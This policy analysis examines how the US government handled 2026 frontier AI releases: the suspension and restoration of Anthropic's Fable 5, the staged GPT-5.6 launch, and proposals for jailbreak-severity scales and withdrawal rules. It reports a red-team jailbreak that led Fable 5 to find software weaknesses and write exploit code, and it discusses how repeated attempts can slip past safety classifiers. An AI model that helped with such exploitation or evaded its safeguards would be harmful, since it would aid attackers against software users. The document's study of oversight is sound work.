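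A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It therefore withheld most of those capabilities from Fable 5's users. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still gain little of use.

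The government had seen the model before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to give many kinds of help it is meant to refuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release.

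At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product,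 and it compared the models only on these weaknesses, which doesn't show how far a patient attacker could have taken the method.

The use of export controls made the order hard to understand. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order by its terms would have left Fable 5 available to every US citizen. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department probably used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never used them to bar every foreign national from a product.

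Two weeks later the department partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all of them were American, although the April and June partners had included many foreign organisations. The State of AI reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time and to require a licence again.

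The letter left Fable 5 switched off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order can be sensible, because an overseer can check a hundred named companies but has to rely on the safeguards for a public release, and the Amazon report had called those safeguards into question.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The protection may be weaker than that figure suggests, because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

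Anthropic also promised the government that, for models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and assign staff to work alongside the evaluators. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of such terms.

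### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over who approved it

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government since about late May and expected to release it in stages, but it didn't expect officials to check every early customer. In late June, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

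The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how they were selected. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* cites OpenAI executives who said that the company sent officials a list and got feedback, but that they couldn't share how the White House decided. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI treated the feedback as binding.

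During the preview, the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company announced a public launch late on 7 July and released all three versions of the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts differ on whether the administration approved OpenAI's release. An unnamed source told Axios that it had. A White House official denied this in a statement that Axios added to *Scoop* (2026), its story of 8 July: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* gives the White House position as neither approving nor disapproving the release.

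Hindustan Times reported that the government had given permission, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote that the White House had cleared the launch. Both relied on Axios, which had one unnamed source, so neither report is independent evidence of approval.

The White House is right about the law, because nothing obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department take a rival's model off the market two weeks before its own preview. The Decoder reports that Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A company in that position will treat an official's doubt as a refusal and take silence as permission. This gives the government much of the power of an approval system, but nobody has to answer for approving GPT-5.6 if it later causes harm.

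### The framework after August

On 4 August, officials went through a draft of the voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it, but the White House decided not to publish it. The June order makes the tests classified, but not the framework.

Some of its content leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" is not clearly defined. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, though Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to include them.

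The exemption is hard to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The best argument for the exemption is that open models usually lag behind the most advanced ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. That argument weakens as open models catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months.

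By September, companies still had no settled answer about how to approach the government, who would review a model, or which models were covered. On 9 September, one person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounts to "you know what I mean". The White House said it was still working with industry on implementation. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders can't look up what it required of later restricted releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

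Anthropic meanwhile continued to release separate public and restricted versions. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### How well the government handled each decision

The table compares the three cases with what an overseer needs for a series of requests. "Not public" means officials may have had the item but haven't released it.

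| | Wider access to Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The first 50 organisations keep access | Officially, use by US nationals only; in fact, no use at all | Preview for about 20 companies; the result if OpenAI had ignored the request was never stated |
| Comparison point | Not public | Not public; Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the market | "Mythos-like" capability |
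| Total risk limit | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Safety case | Not public | Anthropic published its main claims and some evidence | OpenAI published its conclusions about cyber risk |
| Inspection | Not public | Tests before the launch and again before the restoration | Tests by CAISI during the preview |
| Reason for the decision | Two grounds, from an unnamed official | No specific ground in the order, according to Anthropic | Security, from an unnamed source |
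| Rule for withdrawal | Not public | A power to require licences again, without published criteria | Not public |

Inspection was the strongest part of the government's response, because its testers worked directly with the models and their safeguards instead of relying on the developers' descriptions. But the results reached the public mostly through the companies. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's findings provide little support for the suspension. Only the testers could clarify whether they meant the old safeguards too, but *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026) reports that officials told them in June to stop publishing their assessments, after more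 than 40 had appeared.

CAISI also has a small operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigns to it.

The government did worse at explaining its reasons. Anthropic had only a letter without specifics and a spoken description of one jailbreak, so it had to guess what would satisfy the department. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable 5 could return. This condition was useful, but he didn't specify how good the fix had to be.

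Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches unauthorized users or is put to an unauthorized use. The phrase may cover jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the department reversed its decision because of the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or a second look at the Amazon report.

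Another difficulty is that Anthropic had predicted roughly what happened. At the launch it said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that its safeguards were meant to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. A narrow jailbreak therefore didn't contradict the safety argument. It could justify the suspension only if officials had never accepted that argument or thought the Amazon method went further than Anthropic admitted. If officials decided before the launch which findings would stop Fable 5, they haven't published the list.

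Anthropic argued in its defence that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. That baseline deserves suspicion too. The same logic was behind the hip implant with 95 ancestors, but here a release by any company can raise the accepted level of danger. Comparing a model with its competitors helps to show how much harm a suspension prevents, but not whether the risk from models already on the market is acceptable.

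No one publicly set a limit on the whole expansion, either. In about two months, Anthropic went from giving 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to giving about 200 access, and then released a public version that it says reached hundreds of millions of people. Risk grew less than access did, because Fable 5's safeguards withheld the most dangerous abilities. But the safety of the last step therefore depended almost entirely on those safeguards, and an overseer with a total risk limit would have had to decide beforehand how much safeguard failure it could accept.

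Anthropic has proposed something that could serve as a rule for withdrawal. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. A government could decide in advance to give the developer two weeks to repair the fault if the score is low, with the model still available, and to suspend the model immediately if the score is high. A person familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

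But the government shouldn't adopt the companies' version unchanged. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they lose money when a model is suspended. The first point also has the same weakness as OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks, because the scores will fall as existing tools improve.

### Whether the steps won more than one request would have

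OpenAI proceeded in small steps because officials asked for the limited preview; it had wanted a faster and broader release. It got the general release after 13 days, so on the public facts the steps only delayed it. They may still have helped, because the Commerce Department might have treated GPT-5.6 as it had treated Fable 5 if OpenAI had launched to everyone on 26 June. Nobody outside the government knows how likely that was.

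Anthropic's case looks more like a developer winning by persistence, although its requests weren't all for the same thing. In April, officials objected to giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. In June, 150 joined, and a week later the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which gave officials evidence of the benefit that they hadn't had in April. The new partners also had to meet security requirements, and Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. Anthropic itself had considered general release too dangerous in April, so it never made a single large request whose outcome could be compared with that of the smaller ones.

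Under the bargaining models, an overseer that approves more in June than in April may have learned that the risk was lower, or may have found it harder to keep refusing. Telling these apart requires knowing what officials would have accepted in April, what the tests showed at each stage, and whether the objection ended because someone had answered it. The government has released none of this information. The rules also changed midway through the series, when the government issued the executive order and, ten days later, imposed the export controls.

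The order of 12 June also shows that approval can be less secure than a developer thinks. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers and heard no objection, but still had its model suspended three days after launch. A developer that concludes early cooperation doesn't protect it may show officials less next time. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite lesson, since it waited and then released its model without a suspension. Two cases are too few to show which lesson companies will draw.

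Some observers suspected that politics explained the difference, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government also limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got an order after its own. Publishing its reasons would have protected the government as well as Anthropic.

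### What the companies, the administration and their critics want

Both companies cooperated and both disliked the process. During the preview, OpenAI wrote that such government control of access shouldn't "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The day after OpenAI announced the public launch, Altman called the process very productive and said there were things to learn from it. He has reason to be polite, since he will need the same officials' goodwill for his next model, so the earlier statement is probably the better guide to what OpenAI thinks.

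Anthropic objected to the order but not to the idea that a government may block a model. On the day of the suspension, it wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a process that is set by law, transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In November its chief executive made a more detailed proposal for a government power to block models.

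The administration maintains that everything except the export controls was voluntary. It defends the voluntary approach mainly by citing speed and competition with China. Informal talks did move quickly. The order against Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, and GPT-5.6 spent less than two weeks in preview. A formal licensing procedure could easily have taken longer. Because the talks were informal, the department could also change its mind about Mythos 5 without admitting that the first order had been a mistake.

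Critics reply that nobody can plan around rules they can't read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" can't govern such an important technology. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that developers and the public were confused. Chatham House described the government's decisions as flip-flopping, a fair description of June, when US policy on the same two models changed three times. Just Security pointed out that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private orders against single companies.

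Under President Biden, developers had to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Trump ended that requirement. Asad Ramzanali, a former technology official under Biden, told Axios that the Trump administration's current efforts are right in the circumstances, but that the country should never have got into this position. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed a lack of technical staff in government and the neglect of agencies such as CAISI.

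The events of June support part of this criticism. A duty to share test results probably wouldn't have prevented the suspension, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch. A longer review might not have helped either, since thousands of hours of testing hadn't led anyone to stop the release. The government lacked an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be, and a measure milder than an export ban. It could create both under a voluntary system, while a mandatory one would add a duty to give reasons, a way to appeal and the same treatment for every company.

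A statute could still allow for emergencies, for instance by letting officials suspend a model immediately but ending the suspension after ten days unless they had published a reason and named the repair they wanted. Officials could give classified details to the developer and a court instead of publishing them. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reason and name a repair by 22 June, or Fable 5 would have returned eight days before the department withdrew its order.
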